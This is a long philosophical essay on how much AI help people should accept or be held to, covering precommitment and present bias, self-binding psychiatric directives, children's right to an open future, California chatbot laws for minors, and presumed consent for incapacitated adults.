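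Doubting a preference because of what shaped it is paternalistic when people apply that doubt selectively. Experience shapes everyone's preferences. The legislators of 2026 grew up without AI assistants, so their respect for unaided work may have the same source as Irene's contempt for help. The founders of AI companies have spent years surrounded by AI, and some of their enthusiasm may come from that. If shaped preferences didn't count, no one, including these legislators and founders, could decide for Martin.

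Doubt about a preference is also a much better reason to find out more than to overrule the person. Elster insisted that the informed preferences that count should be those of the people concerned, not of some superior body. If Irene's contempt for AI help may be sour grapes, the natural response is to give her access to it and let her ignore it. Martin's friends can tell him why they think he stopped deciding, and his AI could offer him small decisions to practice on. If he refuses all of this, they should normally accept his refusal, as long as he understands the offer and could still go back to running his own life.

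Some protections don't overrule anyone's choices. For example, a rule could forbid companies to train assistants that make people dependent in order to satisfy them more easily. Martin never asked for an assistant like that, and under the rule he could still hand over as many decisions as he liked. The rule would be hard to enforce, because much of the help people really want also makes them less able to do without it.

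Martin might agree to spend a year without AI to find out what he prefers. He would probably ask for it back in the first month, and the people running the trial would need to decide beforehand whether to give it to him.

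## Should people be able to bind their future selves?

Martin could settle this himself before the year began, by telling the people running the trial to ignore him if he asked for his AI back. That would be a *precommitment*, which means restricting your own later options because you expect to choose badly. In the *Odyssey*, for example, Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose songs lured sailors to their deaths, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and ignore his pleas until the ship had passed. In a 1979 book named after the episode, Elster describes Ulysses as not fully rational, because he would give in to the Sirens, but rational enough to know this and plan for it.

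Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gives a more ordinary example. If you expect to want a late movie, you normally ask for a hotel room with a television. But if you know you will watch it and wish now that you wouldn't, you ask for a room without a television. Schelling would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. You predict the same wish in both cases, but in the second you want to frustrate it rather than satisfy it.

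Ruth's hints-only rule is like the room without a television. People can also bind themselves to accept help. A student who knows she will never log on to a tutoring service could ask the tutor to call every Tuesday and keep calling until she answers.

### A plan that works on Tuesday and fails on Wednesday

Economists attribute many broken plans to *present bias*, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose Ruth has a Spanish exercise to hand in on Thursday, so on Wednesday she must either do it or have the AI do it. Doing it herself takes 6 units of effort that day and brings 10 units of benefit later. She gives future effort and benefits half the weight of present ones.

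On Tuesday, the effort and the benefit are both in the future and both count half, so practicing is worth −3 + 5 = +2, and she plans to do it. On Wednesday, the effort counts in full and the benefit still counts half, so practicing is worth −6 + 5 = −1. Having the AI do the exercise takes no effort and teaches her nothing, so it is worth 0, and she asks for the translation. She hasn't learned anything new about Spanish or stopped caring about it since Tuesday.

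Now suppose she arranges on Tuesday to lose 1.5 units immediately if she asks:

| When Ruth is deciding | Practice | Ask the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, planning for Wednesday | +2 | 0 |
| Wednesday | −1 | 0 |
| Wednesday, with a penalty of 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |

Any immediate penalty above 1 makes her keep to the plan, so she never incurs it. A later penalty would have to be above 2, because it too would count for only half.

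A penalty has an advantage over a complete ban because some evenings are worse than others. If Ruth had the flu and the burden of practicing were 12, even on Tuesday she would have wanted to skip it. She could accept a penalty of 1.5 and go to bed, whereas a ban would force her to struggle through the exercise or hand in nothing.

But a small penalty fails on an evening that is only fairly bad. If practicing takes an effort of 8, it is still worth +1 to Ruth on Tuesday but −3 on Wednesday, and she will accept the penalty of 1.5 to avoid it. A penalty of 5 would get her to practice exactly when the effort was below 10, as she would have wanted on Tuesday, but she would lose 5 every time she was really ill. *SwitchTube* (2026), a paper on software that holds people to their own limits, calls finding the right level of strictness a universal challenge for such tools.

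### Locked savings and phone limits

People who know they are present-biased can be expected to sometimes volunteer for a restriction that brings them no other benefit. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 clients an account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Although the account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, 202 clients (28%) opened it.

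After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among clients offered the account than in the control group, a difference of 411 pesos, or about $8. That average includes the 72% who turned the account down, so the effect on those who used it was probably larger. But Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, reports that only about half of the account holders had deposited money after twelve months. Clients could withdraw their money early only with a hospital bill, a family member's death certificate or proof that they were moving away, and none did so in the first six months.

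Phones are closer to AI assistants, because the temptation is always within reach. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults and let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app on their phones. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override a limit immediately. Over 12 weeks, this group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on six tempting apps, a reduction of 16%. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their phone use and still had such limits in the final weeks.

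The participants had volunteered through ads on Facebook and Instagram, and the surveys guided them through choosing limits. Allcott and colleagues think that offering the limits without this guidance would have had a smaller effect. People without limits underestimated their future app use by about 4%, so they may also underestimate how much they need a limit.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In an online course, Patterson (2018) found that students with a commitment device spent 24% more time on coursework than a control group and got higher grades. But in Bisin and Hyndman's *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment* (2019), many students wanted to set their own deadlines, yet the deadlines didn't make them any more likely to finish, and the students set them badly.

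Wanting a restriction doesn't prove that someone needs it either. In *Who Chooses Commitment*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered 1,248 people contracts committing them to go to the gym. Many accepted and exercised more, but some did so because they held mistaken beliefs or didn't know what the contract was worth to them. Allcott and colleagues reply that their own participants kept their limits for 12 weeks, so they weren't just signing up once for something unfamiliar.

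### Can people lock themselves out of AI help?

There seems to be no comparable trial in which people locked themselves out of AI help. The closest evidence comes from students who made rules for themselves or could switch off a restriction. In *AI literacy over tool design* (2026), a study of a programming course, several students had rules such as writing a solution first and using AI only to check it. Others, who had unrestricted AI tools, felt their analytical skills slipping but didn't change how they worked. They said they couldn't stop because the tools were too efficient.

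Many students remove restrictions on AI help when they can do so with a click. *Beyond the Benefits* (2025), a review of research on AI in computing education, cites a study in which half the students disabled such restrictions to see full solutions, often because of time pressure or poor self-regulation. *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025) describes an AI teaching assistant with a "See solution" button. Some students blamed their lack of self-control for clicking it, while others said they used it to learn.

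Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning* describes a three-month experiment in which more than 200 students trained in chess. Some could ask for the best next move at any time, and at first they used this help sparingly. "Self-regulation is hard, even when you know something isn't good for you," said Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers.

A promise might help even if nothing enforces it. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) reports on 50 people who were asked to agree to complete a survey without AI. None of them were suspected of using it, compared with 8% of people who weren't asked, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The promise was also the researchers' idea, so the result shows little about people who choose to restrict themselves.

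Ruth could get around a lock on AI help by opening a rival company's assistant in another browser tab. In the model, this matters less than it seems to, because the nuisance of asking only has to be slightly greater than 1 for her to practice. The lock may therefore still work if opening another account and pasting in the exercise is enough trouble.

### Agreeing in advance to treatment you will refuse

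Some people with bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression, want to write *self-binding directives* while they are well. These instruct doctors to treat them during a future severe episode even if they refuse. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient signs the directive together with a member of the treatment team and can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) note in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* that Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008.

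In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analyzed the written views of 565 people in Britain who reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% supported self-binding directives, 12% rejected them, and the rest were ambivalent. Nearly nine in ten supporters said that illness distorts their thinking. One supporter, who already gave staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

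One opponent answered, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." Another enjoyed being manic and found it productive, but expected psychiatrists to press for treatment anyway. Others worried that they would change their minds and forget to update the document. One had a controlling family and feared being committed to the plan forever.

Only about 6% of people on the charity's mailing list replied to the survey, and people who dislike psychiatry may have been less likely to answer. The survey measured opinions of directives rather than the outcomes of using them. Still, many respondents knew what they would be agreeing to, since a third had experienced involuntary detention (36% of supporters and 25% of opponents).

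Little of this justification applies to Ruth's Spanish rule. Most respondents assumed that a directive would apply only when they could no longer make decisions about treatment. On Wednesday, Ruth is tired, but she understands what she is asking for and what she will miss. Holding her to the rule needs a different justification, such as that she asked for it yesterday and would only have to sit through a dull hour.

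### The Russian nobleman

Holding someone to a promise is harder to defend when their values have changed. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard him as having ceased to exist.

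When he inherits in middle age, he is no longer a socialist and asks her to revoke the document. She refuses because she made her promise to the young man, and she thinks the middle-aged man can't release her from it.

Parfit defends her. He thinks being the same person over time consists of psychological connections, such as memories and character traits, which vary in strength. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), he had already argued that weaker connections make past commitments less binding. If the connections are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self. Only the self who received a promise can release someone from it, so the older man cannot release her from the promise she made to the young socialist.

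Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that, on this view, the young man cannot bind the older one either. If they are different selves, the young man has given away somebody else's inheritance. If they are the same, the husband can release his wife from her promise. Beck adds that about twenty years would have changed her too, so she might no longer be the self who promised.

Suppose that at 25 Martin had ordered his AI never to choose a job for him, even if he begged it to at 40. Beck's objection seems even stronger here. The nobleman could argue that the peasants need his land, but Martin's order would benefit only his younger self, who had firm views about how he should live when he was older.

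Schelling reports that Elster suggested a way to tell which self deserves authority. Usually one self plans ahead and tries to restrain the other, who thinks only about the present episode, and Elster suggested siding with the planner. This test works for Ruth, who makes plans on Tuesday to stop herself on Wednesday but never the reverse. It doesn't work for the nobleman, because he plans carefully at both ages.

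Schelling also noticed that planners write all the essays about self-control. He thought that someone who refuses to get out of bed can't fully appreciate what being late will be like, but he admitted, "I write only when I am awake." In harder cases, he suspected that it was a mistake to look for the authentic self, because both selves may be authentic. We would then have to be fair to two parties who want opposite things.

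People can fairly bind themselves much more over a day than over a decade. Ruth loses an hour on Wednesday, and she will be the one who enjoys speaking Spanish. The older Martin would bear the whole burden of a rule that suited a younger self he barely resembles. A long precommitment could expire every year unless the person renewed it, so that the older self had a say.

People can see reasons both to bind their future selves and to leave them free. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) studied AI agents that could represent people in medical decisions. One participant said that priorities change with age and family circumstances, but still preferred a fixed document to an AI that kept learning. Another thought that wishes expressed with a clear mind should override a family's emotions.

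### Does regret show who was right?

We might hope to settle these disputes by asking people afterwards. Schelling considers a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick*, in which Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale. The crew hold him down while a blacksmith burns the wound closed to save his life. Ahab begs them not to do it, but later he bears no grudge.

Schelling at first thought this was an easy case, since he would thank the crew if he were Ahab. Then he wondered what the thanks would prove, because he would be giving them when he no longer had to face the iron. If his other leg needed the same treatment, he might withdraw his thanks in case the crew took them as permission.

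People can regret either refusing help or accepting it. A novelist who refuses AI help for ten years may regret the three other books she could have finished. If she accepts it, she may regret never having learned to write well by herself. Either way, she compares the life she had with an imagined one, in which she can easily assume everything went well.

The larger difficulty is that her choice may change the standards she uses to judge it, as transformative experiences do. She might come to value slow work after ten years of working alone, or finished books after ten years of help. She might regret either choice, but if she would be glad either way, her gladness can't show which choice was better.

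The absence of regret is no better evidence, for the same reason that Martin's contentment was hard to trust. If the trial held him to a year without AI, the year itself might make him grateful, but he might be just as grateful if the organizers gave in after a month. Nobody can ask a climber whether she regrets her promise if she died after an AI refused to rescue her, so a survey of surviving climbers would make a strict rule look better than it was.

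Regret is better evidence about a choice when the choice hasn't changed the person's values. Ruth cares about Spanish on Thursday for the same reasons she did on Tuesday. If she regrets her Wednesday choice every Thursday for three months, she has good evidence that those choices don't serve her. People who recover from a bipolar episode also return to values they held before it, which makes their later views of treatment more informative than Martin's gratitude would be.

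### Four ways to answer a request for release

An AI that enforces a precommitment needs a rule for what to do when the person asks it to stop. It could refuse, wait a day, consult someone the person named in advance, or comply at once. Suppose Ruth is tired and wants her translation, while a climber who entered a zone without AI help has broken her leg in a storm and is calling for rescue:

| AI's response | Ruth, tired on Wednesday | Climber, in danger of dying |
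|---|---|---|
| Refuse | She practices, even if she has the flu | She may die because of a promise she made when she was safe |
| Wait a day | She practices today and can drop the rule tomorrow | Rescue comes too late |
| Consult her sister | Her sister can tell tiredness from illness, if she answers | A missed call could kill her |
| Comply at once | Her rule lasts until she feels like breaking it | She lives, but the zone is less dangerous than she wanted |

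A one-day wait suits Ruth well because it removes the effect of present bias. On Wednesday, the earliest release she can get starts on Thursday. The effort and benefit of Thursday's exercise are both still in the future, so practicing is worth +2 to her and she has no reason to want the release. If she has really lost interest in Spanish, she will still want the release, and she only has to wait a day for it. The phone limits worked in a similar way.

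Refusal is harder to justify. Schelling pointed out that if he checked into a weight-loss camp in America and then asked to leave, the managers couldn't legally hold him, whatever he had signed. A promise needs someone else to receive it, and the law doesn't enforce promises to oneself. He thought people might deserve more help binding themselves, but he saw dangers. The self that wants to keep a bad habit might act first and bind the self that wants to quit. People also change their minds for good reasons, such as a new medical discovery, and employers, judges and spouses might demand "voluntary" promises. He favored cautious experiments and thought the dangers were smallest when the government didn't enforce the promises.

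He also noticed that precommitments are hard to enforce, because nobody has an interest in checking whether he does twenty push-ups before breakfast. An AI could check every morning at almost no cost. That would make precommitment much more useful, but people could no longer escape foolish vows just because nobody was checking.

Consulting Ruth's sister brings in someone who knows her and can make exceptions. It also gives the sister power over Ruth's evenings, so people with controlling families should be able to name a friend instead, or nobody. For a decision with much higher stakes, a human may still be preferable to an AI acting alone, as some participants in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* thought, but the climber doesn't have time to wait for someone to answer the phone.

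The strongest reason to refuse the climber's call for rescue is that she chose a zone without rescue, and no such zone exists if the AI always comes when she calls. But wrongly leaving her there is much worse than wrongly rescuing her. If the AI rescues her when she would rather have kept her promise, she loses a climb she can try again, whereas she dies if it leaves her there after she has truly changed her mind. She also now knows what it is like to be dying there, which she couldn't fully know on the ground.

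Present bias can't explain her request either. It would lead her to undervalue the decades she stands to lose, but she is asking to live them. The AI should therefore come at once. She can still keep much of what she wanted if it doesn't watch over her and comes only when called. The zone could also ban rescued climbers for a year, which would discourage her from calling just because she was cold and bored, but no one would die to avoid the ban.

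An exception for emergencies lets Ruth cheat by falsely telling her assistant that she is in a Madrid pharmacy with a fever. The bank in the Philippines asked for a hospital bill, and Schelling wanted someone to inspect what a confined person was "screaming about" before ignoring the screams. Today's assistants usually can't check such a story, and a sick tourist shouldn't have to prove it. Her assistant could translate immediately and tell Ruth's sister that Ruth had claimed an emergency. To cheat, Ruth would then have to lie to her sister as well, a burden that may well exceed 1.

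A superintelligence could probably tell whether a person was lying about an emergency, so it could enforce her strict rule and still make exceptions for real emergencies. It might also predict which other requests she would later be glad it had granted. But if it used those predictions to decide when her rule applied, it would be choosing for her how much help she receives.

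## Who should set the level of help for children?

Suppose Daniel is seven and reads slowly. An AI assistant could read every page aloud to him, and he would say yes if his parents asked whether he wanted that. They couldn't rely much on his answer, because he doesn't know what it is like to read easily or what he will want to do at 30. Somebody else has to choose for him, and they are still making a choice if they give him no help.

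Whoever chooses a child's level of help also helps shape the adult who will later judge that choice. Martin was 25 when he began handing his decisions to an AI, so his friends can at least compare him with how he was before. If Daniel's help starts at seven, nobody will have known him as an adult without it. He might grow up grateful for the help or wish he had struggled more, and either opinion could be a product of his upbringing.

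### The right to an open future

In a 1980 essay, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults hold some rights in trust for children. A two-month-old can't walk down a public sidewalk, but someone who cut off his legs would already have violated his right to do so later. Feinberg thought people could also violate a child's future right to choose his religion and his work, by closing off important options before he was old enough to consider them. He called these rights together the child's *right to an open future*.

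The right to an open future counts against both too much AI help and too little. If an AI wrote everything for Daniel until he was 18, he would be legally free to become a journalist but unable to do the job. If his parents refused all AI help and nobody else had time to teach him to read well, he would be unable to do it either.

Feinberg tested his idea on *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court case. Three fathers from Amish churches had kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after eighth grade because they believed that high school would endanger the children's salvation. Wisconsin required attendance until 16, and a county court fined the fathers $5 each. The Supreme Court sided with the fathers. It found that the Amish trained their children well for farm life, and that missing one or two years of school wouldn't harm the children's health or stop them from supporting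 themselves.

Justice Byron White agreed but thought the question was close. He wrote that some of the children might want to be ballet dancers or computer programmers, and that he would have seen the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling. Justice William Douglas dissented in part. He argued that many of these children might one day need the schooling they had missed, citing one Amish church that had lost 30% of its members and reports of losses as high as 50% elsewhere. He wanted the courts to hear from the children themselves. Only one, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and since she shared her father's beliefs, Douglas accepted the exemption for her family but not for the other two. The majority replied that nobody had claimed the children disagreed with their parents, and it left open what should happen if they did.

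Feinberg sided with White. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child’s Right to an Open Future*, finds this inconsistent with Feinberg's view that education should give children as many opportunities as possible. Feinberg thought that missing two years of school mattered little to the children and might be crucial to the survival of the Amish. Bandman asks how many students who miss ninth and tenth grade return for the eleventh. If few do, they lose much more than two years of school. He would replace Feinberg's right to an open future with a right to develop, which includes care and teaching as well as freedom.

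The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling on the Amish doesn't help most parents who have strong opinions about AI. The Court was protecting a three-century-old religious way of life, and it wrote that a personal philosophy like Thoreau's wouldn't have qualified. It also stressed that the Amish were not a group with a new theory of how to raise children for modern life. Parents who read an article and then decide to ban AI, or to let it teach their child everything, are much closer to having such a theory.

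### How open is open enough?

Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that Feinberg's right to an open future can't be used to work out what children are owed. If parents had to keep as many options open as possible, they would have to pay for every kind of lesson. Even a duty not to close options would be too strict. In one of Millum's examples, a local sect admits only people who were baptized as babies, and a father turns down its offer of a free baptism. His daughter can never join, but few people would say he has wronged her.

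Millum also rejects the argument for the right. He argues that cutting off a baby's legs is already an assault on the baby, so the example proves nothing about the rights of the adult the baby will become. And respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If you let me borrow your pen today, it doesn't matter that you would refuse tomorrow. The adult Daniel hasn't decided anything yet, so there is no decision to respect.

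That last step seems too quick, because we can clearly owe things to people who can't yet ask for them. Someone who hides a bomb under a school wrongs the children it injures ten years later, even if they weren't born when he hid it. But it is much less obvious that never having violin lessons injures a child than that a bomb does.

A milder version of the right to an open future, which Millum finds plausible, would entitle children to a reasonable range of skills and options, but we would need other reasons to decide which to include. In a separate paper, *No right to an open future*, Millum argues that the child's interests and other, uncontroversial rights already supply any good reasons there are.

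For AI help, the most useful of these reasons is how hard a skill would be to learn later. Millum notes that some skills are very hard to learn after childhood. If an AI fills in Daniel's first tax return, he can still learn to do it himself at 30, probably in a weekend. Learning to read fluently at 30 would be much harder, and he would miss out on many other things in the meantime. His parents should therefore protect his reading practice much more carefully than his practice with tax forms.

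No upbringing keeps every option open, though. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, questions what it means for a child to have access to options, and points out that the Amish also want their children to live by values the children accept. A boy raised in Chicago would find it about as hard to become Amish as an Amish boy would to become a surgeon. Similarly, a childhood full of AI would prepare Daniel for lives that a childhood without it would make difficult, and vice versa.

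A superintelligence could make this problem worse. Feinberg suggested that parents should follow a child's natural bent from an early age, and a superintelligence might identify Daniel's bent before he could talk. Millum objected that a shy child still benefits from practicing social skills. If an AI developed only Daniel's strongest talent, he could become a superb violinist without ever seriously considering doing anything else.

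### What children lose without help

Daniel has a teacher who can sometimes sit with him, but many children don't. In June and July 2024, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues tested AI tutoring for the World Bank at nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, 2025). Students aged about 15 volunteered, and places were assigned by lottery. Those selected could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school, where they worked in pairs on English with Microsoft's chatbot Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4. Teachers kept them on task and supplied opening prompts that told Copilot to act as a tutor instead of just giving answers.

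Students who won the lottery scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who lost. That would move a student from the middle of the group to ahead of about 59% of it. The winners also scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the school's own English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had.

The researchers offered no extra lessons to students who lost the lottery, though some got into the sessions because a few teachers didn't keep them out. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the AI from that of up to 18 more hours of supervised English. About 64% of the winners took the final test, compared with 50% of the losers, but the gain remained when the researchers adjusted for this. Without one school, the effect on the whole test, which included questions about AI and computers, fell from 0.31 to 0.16. A World Bank team later checked the calculations,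 according to the bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025), but that can't show what extra lessons without AI would have achieved.

De Simone and colleagues estimate that students learned in six weeks what normally takes them one and a half to two years. The estimate is that large partly because these students normally learn so little in a year, which is also the best reason not to keep AI tutoring from them. But they had the kind of AI help that did little harm in the Turkish experiment, and they also had a teacher in the room. Students who were already doing well gained more, as did those from better-off homes, perhaps because many of the poorer students had hardly used a computer before. Giving every child the same assistant could therefore help all of them and still widen the gap between these students and the rest.

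A limit on AI help can also exclude a disabled child completely. A blind girl can't start a physics worksheet full of diagrams until someone or something describes them to her, and she still has to do the physics herself. Daniel's parents can make the same distinction between access to the work and the work itself. If an assistant reads his science book aloud, he can learn science with everyone else, but if it reads his reading book aloud, it does the exercise for him.

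### Parents, schools, the state and AI companies

Feinberg's idea that adults hold rights in trust requires trustees, and Pike (2020), in *The Trust Model of Children’s Rights*, observes that it is unclear who appoints them. Four candidates could decide how much help Daniel gets, and each would probably make different mistakes:

| Who decides | What they know best | What else they want | Likely mistake |
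|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | Daniel's moods, habits and history | Good grades and a quiet evening | Taking finished homework as proof of learning |
| School | What he should be learning, and how others his age are doing | Good results and less marking | One rule for thirty different children |
| State | Averages, and rare disasters | To be seen to act | A broad rule that is slow to change |
| AI company | What he types, and what millions of others type | More use and fewer lawsuits | Taking frequent use as proof of benefit |

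Daniel's parents know him best, but they may not understand the product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes his mother, Maria, as saying that many parents "did not understand the dangers back then." OpenAI had far more information about its product, but *California enacts new curbs on social media for children* (The Standard) reports that the company has acknowledged ChatGPT's safeguards became less reliable as conversations grew longer.

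Parents are still the natural people to start with. They will still be in the child's life next year, and the tutoring trial in California found that students used more help when their parents also got messages about it. But this doesn't entitle parents to decide however they like. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) ties parents' rights to the child's best interest and concludes that parents have significantly fewer rights over their children than people generally think.

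So it would be sensible to split the job. Parents could choose Daniel's setting at home, and his school could decide what help he gets in lessons. The state could set fixed protections for all children. AI companies could build the controls and tell parents what they learn about the effects, without choosing the setting themselves, since they earn more when children use AI more.

A superintelligence might know Daniel better than any of these people do, and it could perhaps forecast the adult he would become with each amount of help. But if several of those adults would be happy with their lives, it couldn't tell from the forecast which one he should become.

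### What California requires

California has made part of this division law. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, covers chatbots that can meet people's social needs and keep up a relationship with them. It sets no minimum age, but it gives companies extra duties only toward users they know are minors. Companies must tell these users they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps against sexually explicit content.

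In September 2026, California passed a stricter law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law," to replace those duties. Companies will have to determine users' ages or treat everyone as a child, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. By default, children will get no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, with no notifications and no lasting memory of their conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these defaults, though the memory rules are different for children aged 16 and over. Parents can also block access for a child under 16.

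Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* adds that independent auditors must check how safe the chatbots are for children. A separate law bans chatbot toys for under-16s for four years. But Governor Gavin Newsom has been unwilling to keep all minors away from chatbots. In 2025 he vetoed a bill that would have barred under-18s from any chatbot unless its maker could ensure that it wouldn't encourage self-harm or have sexual conversations, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*.

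These laws are about companionship and safety, so they do little to control how much of a child's thinking an AI does. Daniel could learn a lot from two hours of hints, but an assistant could write his essay in under a minute. Adam's Law also exempts certain educational chatbots, which leaves many decisions about classroom AI to schools. Companies add their own age limits, such as OpenAI's rule that people must be 18 to have a dot on a personal plan.

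### Daniel at 7, 12 and 16

Giving children control over their level of AI help on a single birthday is crude. Under Article 5 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, governments are to respect the guidance parents give in line with a child's "evolving capacities," so that parents guide less as the child becomes more capable. Most countries have ratified the convention, though the United States has not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* notes. UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, bases its AI guidance on the same convention and asks governments and companies to support children's development as well as their safety.

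Children could be allowed to choose their level of AI help one area at a time. Daniel would get to choose in an area once he could do the basic work without AI and explain what he would miss by handing it over. Age would give a rough starting point, because few people would want to test a child in every area.

When Daniel is 7, his parents and teacher choose how much help he gets. The assistant reads his science book and instructions aloud, but not his reading book, and it doesn't write his sentences. Daniel makes the decisions where a mistake would do little harm, such as whether the assistant helps him invent a story about a dragon. Once a month, his parents listen to him read a page on his own. If his reading is getting worse, they first check whether the assistant has been reading too much to him. If he is stuck and miserable, he may need more help, possibly from a person.

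At 12, Daniel reads well enough but still slowly. For his mathematics homework, he can now choose a hint, an explanation or a similar worked example, but not a finished answer. He still does a short exercise without AI every month, and he sees the result before his parents discuss it with him. If he does badly, they shouldn't immediately take the choice away. Mill thought people develop judgment by using it, and Daniel can't do that if he loses the choice the first time he does badly. He can also ask for a different setting, and his parents have to give him a reason if they refuse.

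By 16 he chooses for himself in most areas. He may drop French and let the assistant translate, even if his grandmother objects. His school still decides what he may use in an exam, and his parents still decide what an AI may do with the family's money. They can argue with him about the rest, but they can't secretly change his setting. If he doesn't trust himself late at night, he can use a one-day wait like Ruth's. The fixed protections for minors stay on until he is 18, because being good at mathematics doesn't make him any safer in a long conversation with a chatbot when he is depressed.

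### When they disagree

Suppose Daniel, at 12, wants the assistant to read everything aloud because his friends notice how slowly he reads. His parents think he will stop improving. He knows more about the embarrassment, and they probably know more about how reading badly would affect him at 30. Under the handover, his opinion counts for more than it did at 7, but how much more isn't specified. Douglas would have made sure somebody asked him, which is a good start, but someone would still have to decide after hearing his answer.

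They could try it for a term and then test his reading. A trial works here because one term does little permanent damage, but it wouldn't work for a disagreement about his whole education. Suppose Daniel were 15 and wanted an AI tutor that his parents' religion forbade. His situation would be roughly the one the Supreme Court declined to rule on in 1972, and waiting until he was 18 would mostly give his parents what they wanted.

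Parents and schools can disagree too. A school might let parents opt their children out of classroom AI, but it wouldn't learn their reasons from a form with one checkbox. One mother may object to a company storing her son's essays, while another may not want an AI to write her child's essays. The school could meet the first objection with a program that stores nothing, and the second with one that gives only hints. If a parent objects to any use of AI, the school should teach her child the same lesson another way instead of sending the child to the library.

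In a school with too few English teachers, the alternative to AI help might be a textbook and no teacher. A parent who opts out there could deprive her child of the best teaching available, but a school that overruled her would be using its own lack of teachers as a reason to ignore her. Neither the right to an open future nor a gradual handover settles whether the parent or the school should decide. Many parents will also never open the letter about opting out, so their children will get whatever the school chose as the default.

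## What about adults who cannot choose for themselves?

Adults can also end up with a default because they are too ill to choose anything else. Suppose Ruth lives alone and has set her assistant to help only when she asks. One morning she has a stroke and can't speak. Her assistant could hear her fall and call an ambulance, but she hasn't asked it to. Under pure opt-in it does nothing, so it treats Ruth the same as someone who has thought about ambulances and refused them.

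Hospitals dealt with this problem long before AI. In an emergency, doctors presume that a patient who can't communicate would consent to treatment, and they treat her. LSU Law's *The Emergency Exception* explains that a reasonable person wouldn't want to miss necessary care because she was too ill to agree to it.

Researchers can check this presumption by asking people while they are well. Medical Xpress' *Study examines patient preferences for emergency treatment of stroke* (2014) reports that most adults in a survey would want clot-dissolving drugs if a stroke left them unable to decide. These drugs can limit brain damage but can also cause bleeding, and some critics had argued that doctors shouldn't weigh such personal risks for a patient who can't decide. *Inability to consent does not diminish the desirability of stroke thrombolysis* (2014) surveyed 2,154 Americans aged 50 and over and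 found that they would want the treatment no less if they were unable to consent.

The presumption will still be wrong for some patients. Medical News Today reported that women, divorced people and people with less education were more likely to refuse the drugs. But the drugs work only in the first hours, so waiting for Ruth to speak would amount to refusing them for her. In a position statement on stroke, Sattin, Chiong and colleagues accept presumed consent in some cases when the patient can't decide, has left no instructions and has nobody available to speak for her.

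An assistant should presume consent only to help that nearly everyone would want and that can't wait until somebody has been asked. LSU Law warns that presumed consent is mainly abused to justify treating chronically ill people who can't consent, when routine care should go through a legal guardian. While Ruth is in hospital, her assistant could write to her children in her style every Sunday, but it shouldn't presume her consent, because the letters aren't urgent and it's far from clear that she would want them.

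### Deciding for Ruth after the emergency

Ruth survives but still can't speak or write, and now there is time to ask what she wants. Many patients are in a similar position. Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't make important decisions for themselves when they come up.

Medical ethics has an order of standards for these cases. Doctors and relatives should first follow any instructions the patient gave earlier, ideally in a written *advance directive*. Without instructions they use *substituted judgment*, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen if she could. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, they choose what is in her best interests. *Supported decision-making* has a different aim, which is to help her make the decision herself. Ruth's daughter could use any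 of these approaches to decide about the letters:

| Approach | What her daughter asks | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier instructions | What did she tell us to do? | No AI help with letters, though she said this when she could write |
| Substituted judgment | What would she choose if she could tell us? | Short letters that contain only what she means |
| Best interests | What would be good for her? | Regular contact with her children, in any form |
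| Supported decision-making | How can she tell us herself? | Show her two drafts and a blank page, and let her point |

Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for putting a patient's instructions first. The instructions are better evidence of what the patient wants than somebody else's guess, and they are also the patient's own decisions. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock made the second point when they said that a directive is an act as well as evidence. Similarly, if Ruth's will leaves her house to her son, a court doesn't ask whether a statistical model would have predicted that choice.

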